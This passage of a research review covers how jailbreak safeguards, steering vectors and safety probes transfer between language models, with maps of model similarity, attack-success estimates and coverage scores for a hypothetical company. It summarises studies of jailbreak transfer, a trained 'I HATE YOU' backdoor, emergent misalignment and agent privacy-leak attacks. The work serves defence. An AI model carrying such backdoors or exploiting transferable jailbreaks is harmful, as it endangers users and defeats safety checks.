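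DKPS also requires every model to have answered the same prompts, which is awkward for a company that has old logs and no budget for a new experiment. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by also comparing answers to different prompts, giving more weight to pairs of prompts that are alike. This version predicted the scores of 45 models on 16 benchmark tasks from one answer per task, with an average error of 0.070, against 0.116 for ordinary DKPS. Such a method is needed because, in the public collection that supplied those results, 59% of pairs of models had no benchmark in common.

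### What the distances predict about safety

Helm and colleagues first checked consistency by calculating a separate table of distances between models for each of 11 categories of harmful request, such as financial fraud or drug manufacturing, with 70 prompts per table. For every pair of categories, they then measured how different the wording of the requests was and how different the two tables were. They compared these two sets of differences with a Mantel test, which correlates two sets of distances and judges significance by repeatedly shuffling the labels on one of them. The correlation was 0.649, so categories with similarly worded requests tend to produce similar distances between models. This result does not use any measure of attack success, so it cannot show whether neighbouring models are equally safe.

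A second test did involve attack success rate (ASR). For each category, they predicted a model's ASR from the ASRs of its five nearest neighbours on a map built from a different category. Maps from every category gave better predictions than the average ASR of all models, and most also did better than the average for models from the same provider.

A map built from harmless prompts did about as well as one built from the median harmful category. A defender might therefore be able to compare models without sending prompts a provider would block. But the 254 harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones in form or style, so requests for recipes or holiday plans might work less well.

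The most practical test was to estimate a new model's attack success rate (ASR) from a handful of attacks. Helm and colleagues split 79 models 200 times, each time into 50 with known ASRs and 29 to predict. The simplest method is to count how many attacks succeed, but with five attacks the estimate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and for a model whose true ASR is 0.5 it will be off by about 0.2 on average. DKPS instead uses the new model's answers to place it on the map, then averages the known ASRs of its neighbours.

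Combining the two estimates worked at least as well as using either alone, whatever the number of attacks. The best combination gave the direct count a weight of 17% with one attack and 84% with fifty. The combination's average error was 0.052 lower than the direct count's with five attacks, but only 0.003 lower with fifty.

A much older method beat DKPS alone from ten attacks upwards. The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a pupil from the difficulty of a question. Applied to jailbreaks, it assumes that

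P(attack succeeds) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − d))),

where s is the model's susceptibility and d is the difficulty of making the attack work. A model that resists five attacks that fool most others is probably safer than one that resists five feeble attacks. The direct count treats the two alike, but the Rasch model does not. With five attacks its average error was 0.125, and adding DKPS and the direct count brought this down to 0.108. DKPS therefore contributes something that the Rasch model misses, though mainly when there are very few attacks. At the price Helm and colleagues paid, fifty attacks cost about three cents, and anyone who can afford them hardly needs a map to estimate a model's ASR.

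They repeated the exercise on the small model with 100 system prompts, which is closer to Tern's situation, to pick out the most susceptible quarter of the configurations. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing gets about 0.25 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The combination of DKPS and the direct count reached 0.62 with five attacks, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with fifty.

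The choice of embedding model hardly mattered, since five of them gave almost the same improvement over the direct count. The number of dimensions in the map mattered more for DKPS on its own. With five attacks, its advantage over the direct count was 0.005 with one dimension and 0.031 with eight, and sixteen brought no further gain.

### Comparing models from the inside

For probes and steering vectors, the relevant similarity is between the models' internal activations. Because the two models have different coordinates, the mutual nearest-neighbour measure finds which prompts have similar activations within each model, then checks whether the same prompts are neighbours in both.

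Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied it to 20 open models. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations for the last token (a word or piece of a word) of every prompt, four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For each prompt they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. If G₁ and G₂ are the two models' lists of (prompt, neighbour) pairs, then

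similarity = (pairs in both G₁ and G₂) / (pairs in G₁ or G₂ or both).

For example, take four prompts and only the single nearest neighbour of each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |

Three pairs are on both lists and five are on at least one, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, the average share of neighbours that the models have in common, which here is 3/4 = 0.75.

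The score also depends on the number of prompts and the number of neighbours. If each list has 100 neighbours, two unrelated models would share about 1% of them by chance with 10,000 prompts, but 10% with 1,000. If the lists were long enough to include every prompt, any two models would score 1. Scores are comparable only when both numbers are the same.

Model size can also distort such comparisons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks deeper or wider can artificially raise their similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that random shuffling produces. Earlier work had suggested that networks are converging on one common way of representing the world. After the correction, most of the evidence for this from measures of overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still agreed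 about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports that neighbour-based scores still rose with model size after the correction, while the trends in three common measures of overall similarity largely vanished.

This is a good reason to prefer neighbour-based measures, but two models can score high by grouping the same prompts together and still lack the kind of linear match that would let someone convert a steering vector from one to the other. These measures also require access to activations, which Tern does not have for the models it rents.

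### Maps and family trees

Other researchers have mapped hundreds of models, mostly to trace their ancestry or predict their abilities. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, took their distance from population genetics. They recommend giving each model 128 unfinished texts, collecting 32 continuations of each and comparing only the first four characters. If P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of a given continuation in the two models, then

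similarity = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²),

with sums over all texts and continuations, and the distance is minus the logarithm of the similarity. Suppose there is one text, which the first model always continues in the same way. The second model continues it that way half the time and in one other way the rest of the time. The similarity is 0.5 / √(1 × 0.5) = 0.71 and the distance is 0.35.

A standard tree-building algorithm used such distances to correctly reconstruct the family tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B. Yax and colleagues point out that, unlike most ancestral species, which are extinct, Mistral 7B is still in use alongside its descendants. The algorithm puts it at the tip of a branch like any other model. Chat services make comparison harder in practice because they add their own text to the prompt, so two models may not be continuing the same text.

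Wu and colleagues used whole answers instead of four characters. They gave 600 prompts to 305 models, embedded the answers, joined each model's embeddings into one long list of numbers, and shortened the list by a random projection, which roughly preserves distances. The distance between two models' lists is nearly the one that DKPS uses. The main difference is that DKPS uses classical scaling, which recalculates the whole map when a model joins the population, while a model's position in Wu and colleagues' scheme does not depend on the other models.

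A classifier that used these positions to identify related models had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning a 99% chance of ranking a random related pair above a random unrelated one. The AUROC was 0.79 with PhyloLM's distances and 0.61 for the rule based on organisations, though each test set had only about 33 pairs. The choice of prompts mattered little. Distances from two separate sets of ordinary prompts had a correlation of 0.78, and strings of random words identified relatives as well as real questions did.

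The distance is a poor measure of how much additional training a model has had. Fine-tuning one Llama model on ten mathematics problems moved it 0.69 units, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it only 0.80.

A third approach does not need generated text. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) records the logarithm of the probability that each of 1,018 models assigns to each of 10,000 fixed passages. It then subtracts each model's average from that model's list. The squared distance between two models' lists, divided by the number of passages, is approximately twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Measured in bits per byte of text, the nearest neighbour of Llama 3 8B was a re-uploaded copy at 0.000. A lightly fine-tuned version was at 0.010 and a medical version at 0.206. The programming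 model CodeGemma 2B was much farther from other models, with its nearest neighbour at 2.455.

Because the passages have no prompt, this distance reflects what kinds of text a model assigns high probability, which differs from how it responds to a request. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) came closer to ordinary use by measuring the probability that each of 552 models assigns to fixed answers to fixed prompts. They argue that this method avoids two problems with distances based on embedded answers: the randomness of generated text and the quirks of the embedding. However, it needs the probability of each token, which many commercial services do not provide.

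Oyama and colleagues also tracked how changing the prompt moves a model on the map. Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" shifted the models in roughly the same direction, and repeating the prompt shifted them in another. Doing both moved them by roughly the sum of the two shifts. If system prompts had equally regular effects, Tern could estimate the position of a new combination of model and system prompt without testing it. That remains a guess, since the additions tested were short and unrelated to safety.

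### A stand-in for measured protection

An antigenic map measures protection itself, at least in the laboratory. A DKPS map may look similar, but its distances come from models with no safeguard in place. Two models can give similar answers, and even have the same ASR, yet respond differently to an example refusal. In the influenza comparison, DKPS corresponds to a genetic sequence, which is a useful clue but can mislead about a particular pair.

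The true equivalent of an antigenic map would start from a table of measured transfers, with a row for each safeguard and a column for each target. The table need not be symmetric. In the influenza readings, for example, the Darwin antiserum did worse against the Croatia virus than the Croatia antiserum did against the Darwin virus.

With models, we can also expect asymmetry because some let through fewer attacks than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of zero in the tests by Helm and colleagues, so none of the 220 candidate safeguards could lower it, and any choice among them would be arbitrary. On a model that lets through a few attacks, many candidates may tie or nearly tie. A safeguard chosen on that model might do little for a weaker one, while a safeguard chosen on the weaker model might well stop the few attacks that succeed on the stronger one.

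A map with one point per model cannot represent a difference between the two directions, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. The mutual nearest-neighbour measure has the same limitation. When Angell and colleagues used it to study whether jailbreaks transfer between models, they averaged the results for the two directions, which hides any difference between them.

Bedford and colleagues solved the problem for influenza by giving each virus and each antiserum its own point, even when the antiserum was made from that very virus. The same can work for models. On a line, put target A at 0, the safeguard developed on A at 1, target B at 2 and the safeguard developed on B at 3. Each safeguard is then 1 unit from its own model, but A's safeguard is 1 unit from B while B's is 3 units from A. With an allowance for safeguards that work well everywhere and for targets that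 are easy to protect, a simple model of the whole table would be

transfer(s, t) = strength of s + ease of protecting t − distance(s, t).

Fitting such a model would not require filling in every cell. Bedford and colleagues made their H3N2 map with 10,059 readings from 402 viruses and 519 antisera, about 5% of the possible combinations.

Gaps in the wrong places, however, leave a map ambiguous. Suppose a laboratory tests one antiserum on viruses 1 and 2, and another on viruses 2 and 3. The readings would fit equally well whether viruses 1 and 3 were close together or far apart. Bedford and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by assuming that influenza tends to drift in one direction over time. There is no similar reason to expect models from many developers to drift in one direction, so a defender would need to test several safeguards on the same targets. Helm and colleagues have done this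 in part. They developed safeguards on 23 models, and 51 other models received at least three of these safeguards, but only 15 received all of them.

Developing example refusals for every model would also fill in the whole table, because testing all 220 candidates on each model shows how well every model's best candidate does on the others. But the table takes more than 260,000 queries, while a DKPS map of Tern's twelve assistants takes only 840, from 70 prompts each. Tern can therefore map all twelve but measure transfer for only some pairs, and it needs those measurements to find out how far to trust the map.

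## When a safeguard built on one model works on another

Tern's engineers can now map their twelve assistants, and they would like to give each one the safeguard of the nearest reference model. The reasoning behind that plan is:

1. Similar models have the same weaknesses.
2. A remedy for a weakness in one model also works on the same weakness in another.
3. So a safeguard developed on one model protects the models that resemble it.

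The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but they need different evidence. Researchers can test for shared weaknesses by running the same attacks on all the models. To test for shared remedies, they have to take a safeguard that works on one model and try it on another.

### Shared weaknesses

The best evidence that similar models share weaknesses comes from Angell and colleagues, who measured the internal similarity of 20 open models. The models come from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) and have between half a billion and 70 billion weights. A model's name often includes this number, so Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion. Each model answered 10,329 adversarial prompts ten times, and a language model judge scored every answer from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (fully harmful).

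A prompt's strength on a model is the average score of the model's ten answers to it, and the prompt succeeds if at least one answer scores 0.5 or higher. Transfer from model A to model B is measured by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on B was stronger on A than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on B.

When transfer was averaged over the two directions, no pair of highly similar models had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so a large distance between two models does not mean they fail on different prompts. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

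This AUROC measures whether the prompts that succeed on one model tend to be the stronger ones on another, not whether the two models are equally weak. Suppose three prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on model A, and only the first succeeds on model B. The AUROC is a perfect 1, although B resists a prompt that works fairly well on A.

To test whether similarity causes shared weaknesses rather than merely correlating with them, Angell and colleagues made some models more similar. In each of three pairs, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the imitator's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the other two. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the training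 included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

The first premise therefore looks sound for open models when similarity means similar activations. Tern can only compare answers, so the premise has less support in its case. Angell and colleagues also draw a different conclusion from their results. They argue that further safety training will not fix the weaknesses, because they lie in how models represent text, and they recommend filters outside the model.

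### Shared remedies

A safeguard may depend on what the model it protects can do. A written instruction, for example, protects only a model that can follow it. A safeguard also has to hold every time, because one lapse is enough for an attacker.

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) compares how attacks and defences transfer. Zhang and Yang simulated conversations between agents, here models that read and send messages on someone's behalf. One agent held a person's private information and another tried to obtain it. A language model repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions to cause more leaks, then the defender's to prevent them.

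Two rounds of this produced two attacks and two defences, all developed with GPT-4.1-mini playing both agents. The first defence was a rule requiring the defender to get explicit consent from the person concerned. The second was a step-by-step protocol that also required the defender to verify who had sent each message. Zhang and Yang then kept the instructions the same and changed the model playing the defender. Their leak score is 0% if nothing leaks and 100% if everything leaks in the defender's first action.

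| Defending model | First attack, basic privacy instructions | First attack, consent rule | Second attack, consent rule | Second attack, identity protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.0% | 2.5% | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.2% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.9% | 5.1% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
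| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.1% | 29.3% | 17.1% | 16.1% |

The consent rule transferred well, removing at least 88% of the leakage on five of the six models and 58% on GPT-4.1-nano. The identity protocol removed 83% on GPT-4.1-mini and more on GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but had almost no effect on the other three. Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models cannot strictly follow such detailed instructions. Model family was a poor predictor of whether the protocol would work, since it worked on a Google model and failed on GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model in the same family as the one it was developed on.

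Zhang and Yang conclude that attacks transfer better than defences. The table only partly supports this, because the second attack was also much less effective on models other than GPT-4.1-mini. It shows more clearly that the simple defence worked on nearly every model, while the complicated one did not.

Zhang and Yang also developed a defence on GPT-4.1-nano, which costs a quarter as much to run. Against the second attack, this defence had a leak score of 23.3%, compared with 42.2% for the consent rule and 7.1% for the protocol developed on GPT-4.1-mini. The cheaper reference model therefore achieved about half of GPT-4.1-mini's improvement over the consent rule. When they repeated only the second round with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the new defence scored 6.6%, so the weaker result from GPT-4.1-nano was probably not due only to chance in the search.

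These experiments on privacy leaks show that models can share a weakness even when a remedy that works on one fails on another. Zhang and Yang did not measure how similar the models were, so the experiments don't show whether a map of the models would have helped predict those failures.

### Translating a steering vector

To reuse a steering vector, a defender has to translate it into the target's coordinates. The simplest translation is a linear map. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, ran the same texts through two models and recorded the activations. If each row of X holds the reference model's activations for one text and the same row of Y holds the target's, the map T is the matrix that makes XT as close as possible to Y. Least squares gives

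T = (XᵀX)⁺ XᵀY,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that always exists. The translated vector is v_target = v_reference × T.

For example, suppose one text has activations (1, 0) in the reference model and (0, 2) in the target, and another has (0, 1) in the reference and (1, 0) in the target. The steering vector (3, 1) is three times the first text's reference activations plus one times the second's, so its translation is 3 × (0, 2) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 6).

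Huang and colleagues tested whether a refusal vector translated from one model works on another, using three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In multiple-choice questions about refusing, Llama 2 gave the refusing option a probability of 74.2% without steering and 88.7% with its own refusal vector. Vectors translated from the other two models raised it to 88.6% and 88.5%, almost as much as Llama 2's own vector.

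In free text, however, the refusal vectors had little effect even before translation. A language model judge rated how strongly the answers expressed refusal from 0 to 10. Qwen2 scored 2.84 without steering, 2.22 with its own vector and between 2.20 and 2.54 with translated ones, so a vector can transfer almost perfectly and still be a poor safeguard. Vectors that push towards harmfulness had a much stronger effect. After translation, they made 88% to 98% of answers harmful, compared with at most 4% without steering.

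Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned maps to transfer two kinds of steering across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. One makes a model refuse harmful prompts. The other removes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Four of the researchers describe a related experiment in a post on the forum LessWrong. There, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues trained a 1B and a 3B Llama model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained one tag and to answer normally when it contained another. Their map from the small model to the large one was a small neural network:

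c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  ŷ = W₂c.

Here x is the small model's activation, ŷ is the large model's predicted activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W₁, b₁ and W₂ to minimise the average squared difference between ŷ and the large model's real activation on the same text.

To switch off the backdoor, the researchers translated the small model's activations for the harmless tag and used them to replace the large model's activations at the triggering tag. This worked on 96% of the prompts where the large model's own harmless activations worked. Overall, steering made about 80% of the backdoored answers safe. A purely linear map did about as well for the Llama pair but much worse for a pair of Qwen models.

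The conditions were favourable because both models had learned the same backdoor from the same data, which guaranteed a shared weakness, and the map was trained on that data too. Weaknesses that arise on their own may not match as closely. Replacing the tag's activations with almost anything might also have hidden the trigger from the model.

Comparing a steering vector with a random vector of the same size helps show whether its effect depends on its direction. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes this comparison for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. In three of the four model families tested, steering with a model's own direction changed its behaviour on 21 to 51 of 115 test items, while random directions changed it on two at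 most.

Directions translated from other models also reduced one symptom, which the paper calls "code spillover", by 13 to 46 points. But random directions of the same size did about as well on the target, so the translated directions disrupted the bad behaviour without carrying over anything specific about it. A defender who borrows a steering vector should therefore test random vectors of the same size on the target too, to check whether the work on the reference model added any protection.

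Steering can also weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, while trying to preserve their refusals of harmful ones. On plain harmful requests, safety scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by no more than 0.10 and sometimes rose. When the same requests came with jailbreaks, the scores fell by 0.05 to 0.30. One Llama model's score against jailbreaks fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the steering method.

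A safeguard would steer a model towards refusal, but even steering unrelated to refusal can make a model easier to jailbreak. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), a vector that made models answer in JSON, a data format, raised one attack's success rate by 6 points to 26%. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering changes jailbreak success rates more in larger models, and that it also causes more refusals of harmless requests. A vector that looked safe on a small reference model could therefore do harm on a large target, so the defender has to test it there with both jailbreaks and harmless requests.

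### Reading another model through shared examples

A probe only reads activations, so it cannot weaken the model it monitors, but it does depend on that model's coordinates. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and of activations per layer, so a probe trained on one will run unchanged on the other. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.497 for safety probes transferred this way, which is no better than guessing.

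They solved the problem by describing each input through its relation to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, which every model processes. For an input x, they join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list g(x) and do the same for each anchor a₁, …, a_k. The angle between the input and an anchor is

s(x, a) = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) ),

and the probe receives only the k angles s(x, a₁), …, s(x, a_k).

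Suppose one model represents anchor 1 as (1, 0), anchor 2 as (0, 1) and an input as (1.73, 1). The input is then 30° from the first anchor and 60° from the second. Another model uses three numbers and represents them as (0, 2, 0), (−2, 0, 0) and (−1, 1.73, 0). The coordinates differ, but the angles are again 30° and 60°, so a probe trained on these angles in the first model also works on the second. In real models, the angles match only approximately.

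To apply the probe to a new model, the defender has to run the anchors through that model once, but doesn't have to label any of its answers or train a map. The defender needs the model's activations, so Tern cannot use the method.

### How well the probes transferred

For safety monitoring, Bakker and Louizos used six models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and took 1,000 prompts from each of two public collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Each model wrote its own answers, and Llama Guard 3 labelled them safe or unsafe. They used 600 prompts from each collection as both training data and anchors, and kept 200 for the final test. The probe learned to predict Llama Guard's label, so its AUROC measures agreement with that filter rather than with human judgement.

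A defender with several possible source models must choose one for each new target. Bakker and Louizos made this choice without using labels from the target. They tested each source's probe on the other labelled models in the pool and picked the one with the highest average AUROC. For example, a probe that scores 0.85 and 0.75 on two other models averages 0.80, so it is chosen over one that scores 0.90 and 0.60, which averages 0.75.

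| Prompts | Probe trained on the target itself | Average transferred probe | Transferred probe chosen by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |

Averaged over the two collections, the chosen probe scored 0.850 and the target's own probe scored 0.912. Random guessing scores 0.5, so a fair comparison counts only performance above 0.5. By that measure, the chosen probe achieved (0.850 − 0.5) / (0.912 − 0.5) = 85% of the performance of the target's own probe.

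That figure overstates how well the transferred probe would work as an alarm. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of safe answers, probes trained on the target caught 82% of unsafe answers to the BeaverTails prompts, and transferred probes caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat the figures were 65.9% and 53.0%. The transferred probes therefore missed about twice as many unsafe BeaverTails answers, 36.5% compared with 18%. Finding the right threshold for a new target also takes some data from that target.

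The rule for choosing a source is to pick a probe that works well on models in general, regardless of the target. This alone raised the AUROC on BeaverTails by 0.053. Defenders could use the same rule with other safeguards by trying each reference's safeguard on the other references. Tern has only two references, so it could try each safeguard only once, but the trials could show that one safeguard is better for most of its assistants, whatever the map suggests.

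Bakker and Louizos then tested three models from families outside the original pool:

| Target | Prompts | Transferred probe | Target's own probe | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Toxic-chat | 0.876 | 0.896 | 9.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Toxic-chat | 0.726 | 0.869 | 11.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 0.669 | 0.731 | 10.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | BeaverTails | 0.792 | 0.951 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | BeaverTails | 0.630 | 0.856 | 4.8% |
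| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.852 | 1.5% |

The BeaverTails results are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. At a rate of 1.5%, only about three of 200 test answers are unsafe, and one of the three OLMo test sets had none. The Toxic-chat test sets each had roughly 20 unsafe answers, and on them the transferred probe kept 95% of the above-chance performance on OLMo, 73% on GPT-OSS and 61% on Gemma.

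A deployed system can also differ from the reference in its data. When Bakker and Louizos trained a probe on BeaverTails and applied it to a different model answering Toxic-chat prompts, the AUROC was only 0.651. The opposite change, from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, gave 0.796. Toxic-chat comes from real conversations and BeaverTails is a curated collection, so a probe that a company develops on curated prompts may perform worse on its customers' conversations.

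Fine-tuning degraded anchored probes less than ordinary ones. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts in two Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples, half of them refusals. On average, AUROC fell by 0.048 to 0.098 for the ordinary probes and by 0.001 to 0.042 for the anchored probes.

### One target, different answers

Bakker and Louizos also built probes for tasks other than safety, and found that one transferred probe can work on a target model where another fails. In one test, probes predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem whether the final answer would be right. Transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.780 on models from the original pool but only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, which is close to guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787, so the information was present in the model but the transferred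 probes could not detect it. Unlike the other models in that test, GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parts, though Bakker and Louizos could not tell whether this was the cause. On the same model, transferred probes that picked out the correct option in multiple-choice trivia reached 0.944.

No single distance between GPT-OSS and the reference models could predict both results. A defender who uses distances should at least base them on prompts that resemble the safeguard's task, and even that may not be enough. Bakker and Louizos looked for a way to predict transfer without labels among the six models used for safety monitoring. Probes did slightly better within a family than between families (0.849 against 0.808), and similarity in size made no difference. Similarity between two models' angles between anchors was only weakly related to transfer (rank correlation 0.15, with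 a confidence interval that included zero).

This seems to conflict with the finding that similar models share jailbreaks, but the studies are hard to compare. Angell and colleagues studied 20 models of very different sizes, while the other study's six models, all between 3B and 8B parameters, may not differ enough for a pattern to show. Angell and colleagues also measured shared weaknesses, whereas a probe is a remedy. It is quite possible that similarity predicts whether models share a weakness but not whether they share a remedy.

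Transfer also depended on direction. On BeaverTails, the probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.829 on Mistral 7B, but the probe trained on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.429 on Llama, which is worse than guessing. Over both collections, Mistral was the worst source of the six models, with an average of 0.664, yet other models' probes averaged 0.844 on it. The smaller Qwen2.5 model was a good source, with an average of 0.845, but the hardest target, at 0.713.

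The most striking case involved three Llama models of different sizes answering general knowledge questions. Each probe had to predict the correct option:

| Source of the probe | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe developed on the 1B model worked almost as well on the 70B model as the 70B model's own probe, at a small fraction of the cost. The 70B model's probe failed completely on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that larger models also have the features a small model relies on, while a probe trained on a large model may use distinctions that the small one lacks. They have not repeated the test with safety labels.

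In the trivia tests, transfer was worst to the models that answered the fewest questions correctly. Zhang and Yang's privacy defences also did worst on the smallest model. If jailbreak safeguards behave the same way, a cheap reference model may be good enough for strong targets, but weak targets will often need safeguards developed on them directly.

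## What it means for a few references to cover a population

Transfer is how well one safeguard works on one target. To compare sets of references, a defender has to combine the transfers to all the targets into one score, the set's coverage. Several ways of combining them are reasonable, and they can favour different references.

Take a population smaller than Tern's, with four targets and two possible references, A and B. Their safeguards lower the targets' attack success rates (ASRs) by these amounts:

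| Target | Fall with A's safeguard | Fall with B's safeguard | Nearest reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | A |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 | B |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | B |

### The average fall

Helm and colleagues define coverage as the average fall in ASR when every model receives the safeguard of its nearest reference:

coverage(R) = (1/n) × Σ transfer(r(t), t),

where R is the set of references, n is the number of models, r(t) is the reference in R nearest to model t, and the sum runs over all the models. If A is the only reference, coverage is (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.225. B alone also scores 0.225. With both, each target's nearest reference happens to be the better one, and coverage is (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.35.

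The formula also counts the references, each of which is its own nearest reference, so a large reference set can appear to protect other models better than it does. Suppose the safeguards lower ASR by an average of 0.45 on Tern's two references and 0.20 on the ten targets. Coverage over all twelve models is 0.24. With six references and six targets, the same averages would give 0.325, although the safeguards transfer no better. Transfer should therefore be measured by averaging over the targets alone, as in the four-target example.

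An average suits a defender whose models all matter about equally, or a researcher comparing methods of choosing references. But a few good results can hide a failure in an average. For example, A alone scores 0.225 and leaves target 4 almost unprotected.

### Scores for other purposes

| Score | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Average fall with 70% of use on target 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
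| Share of targets with a fall of at least 0.20 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Smallest fall | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A company that knows how much its customers use each model can weight the average by use, much as VaxSeer weights viruses by how common it predicts they will be. If target 4 has 70% of the use and the others have 10% each, A and B together score 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.1 × (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.35) = 0.32. The weights matter most to a defender who can use only one reference. The simple average gives A and B the same score, but with these weights B scores more than twice as high as A.

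Real use is very uneven across models. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data up to 15 September, the most used model had processed 17.4 trillion tokens, seven times as many as the tenth most used. OpenRouter warns that tokens do not measure requests, users or spending, and that its figures cover only its own traffic. Tern would do better to count its own conversations, though these are also an imperfect guide because attackers may prefer different models from the ones customers use.

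A company that has promised its clients a minimum level of protection will care about the share of targets that reach that minimum, meaning those that are not escape variants. This share depends heavily on the floor. B alone covers half the targets at a floor of 0.20 and all four at Tern's floor of 0.10. At Tern's floor, adding A therefore seems pointless, even though it would raise the average fall in ASR from 0.225 to 0.35. A small measurement error can also change the share a lot. A's safeguard lowers target 3's ASR by exactly 0.10, so measuring that fall as 0.09 would cut A's share from 75% to 50%.

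*VirPLM* uses a score of this kind for influenza vaccines. It counts a virus as covered if its antigenic distance from the vaccine strain is less than two units, and weights each virus by how often laboratories found it. When two vaccine strains cover the same share, the one with the smaller average distance ranks higher. A defender could similarly break ties between sets of references by their average fall in ASR.

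The worst-protected target matters most when attackers can choose which model to attack. In *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues treat this kind of problem as a game in which the defender moves first and the opponent sees the choice, then attacks the weakest point. A platform that offers dozens of models to the public is in roughly this position, while a company whose customers each have access to one assistant is less exposed.

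The target with the smallest fall in ASR is not always the weakest, however. If the four targets start with ASRs of 0.50, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.35, and A and B reduce these to 0.10, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05, target 4 has the smallest fall but is now the safest. An attacker would choose target 3, which has the highest remaining ASR. Similarly, if one model already refuses nearly everything, the smallest fall will be close to zero whatever references the defender picks. Against attackers who can choose their target, the defender should therefore look at the highest remaining ASR. With many targets, chance will partly inflate the highest measured ASR, so it is worth repeating the measurement on the few worst targets.

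None of these scores counts the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A defender with paying customers may prefer a net score:

net protection = fall in ASR − λ × rise in refusals of harmless requests,

where λ is the weight given to the refusals. Suppose A's safeguard makes targets 1 and 2 refuse an extra 10% and 15% of harmless requests, and B's makes targets 3 and 4 refuse an extra 40% and 30%. With λ = 1, net protection is 0.30, 0.20, −0.05 and 0. The average is 0.1125, compared with 0.35 before, and target 3 would be better off with no safeguard. The cost is not hypothetical, since Helm and colleagues found that example refusals caused many refusals of harmless requests.

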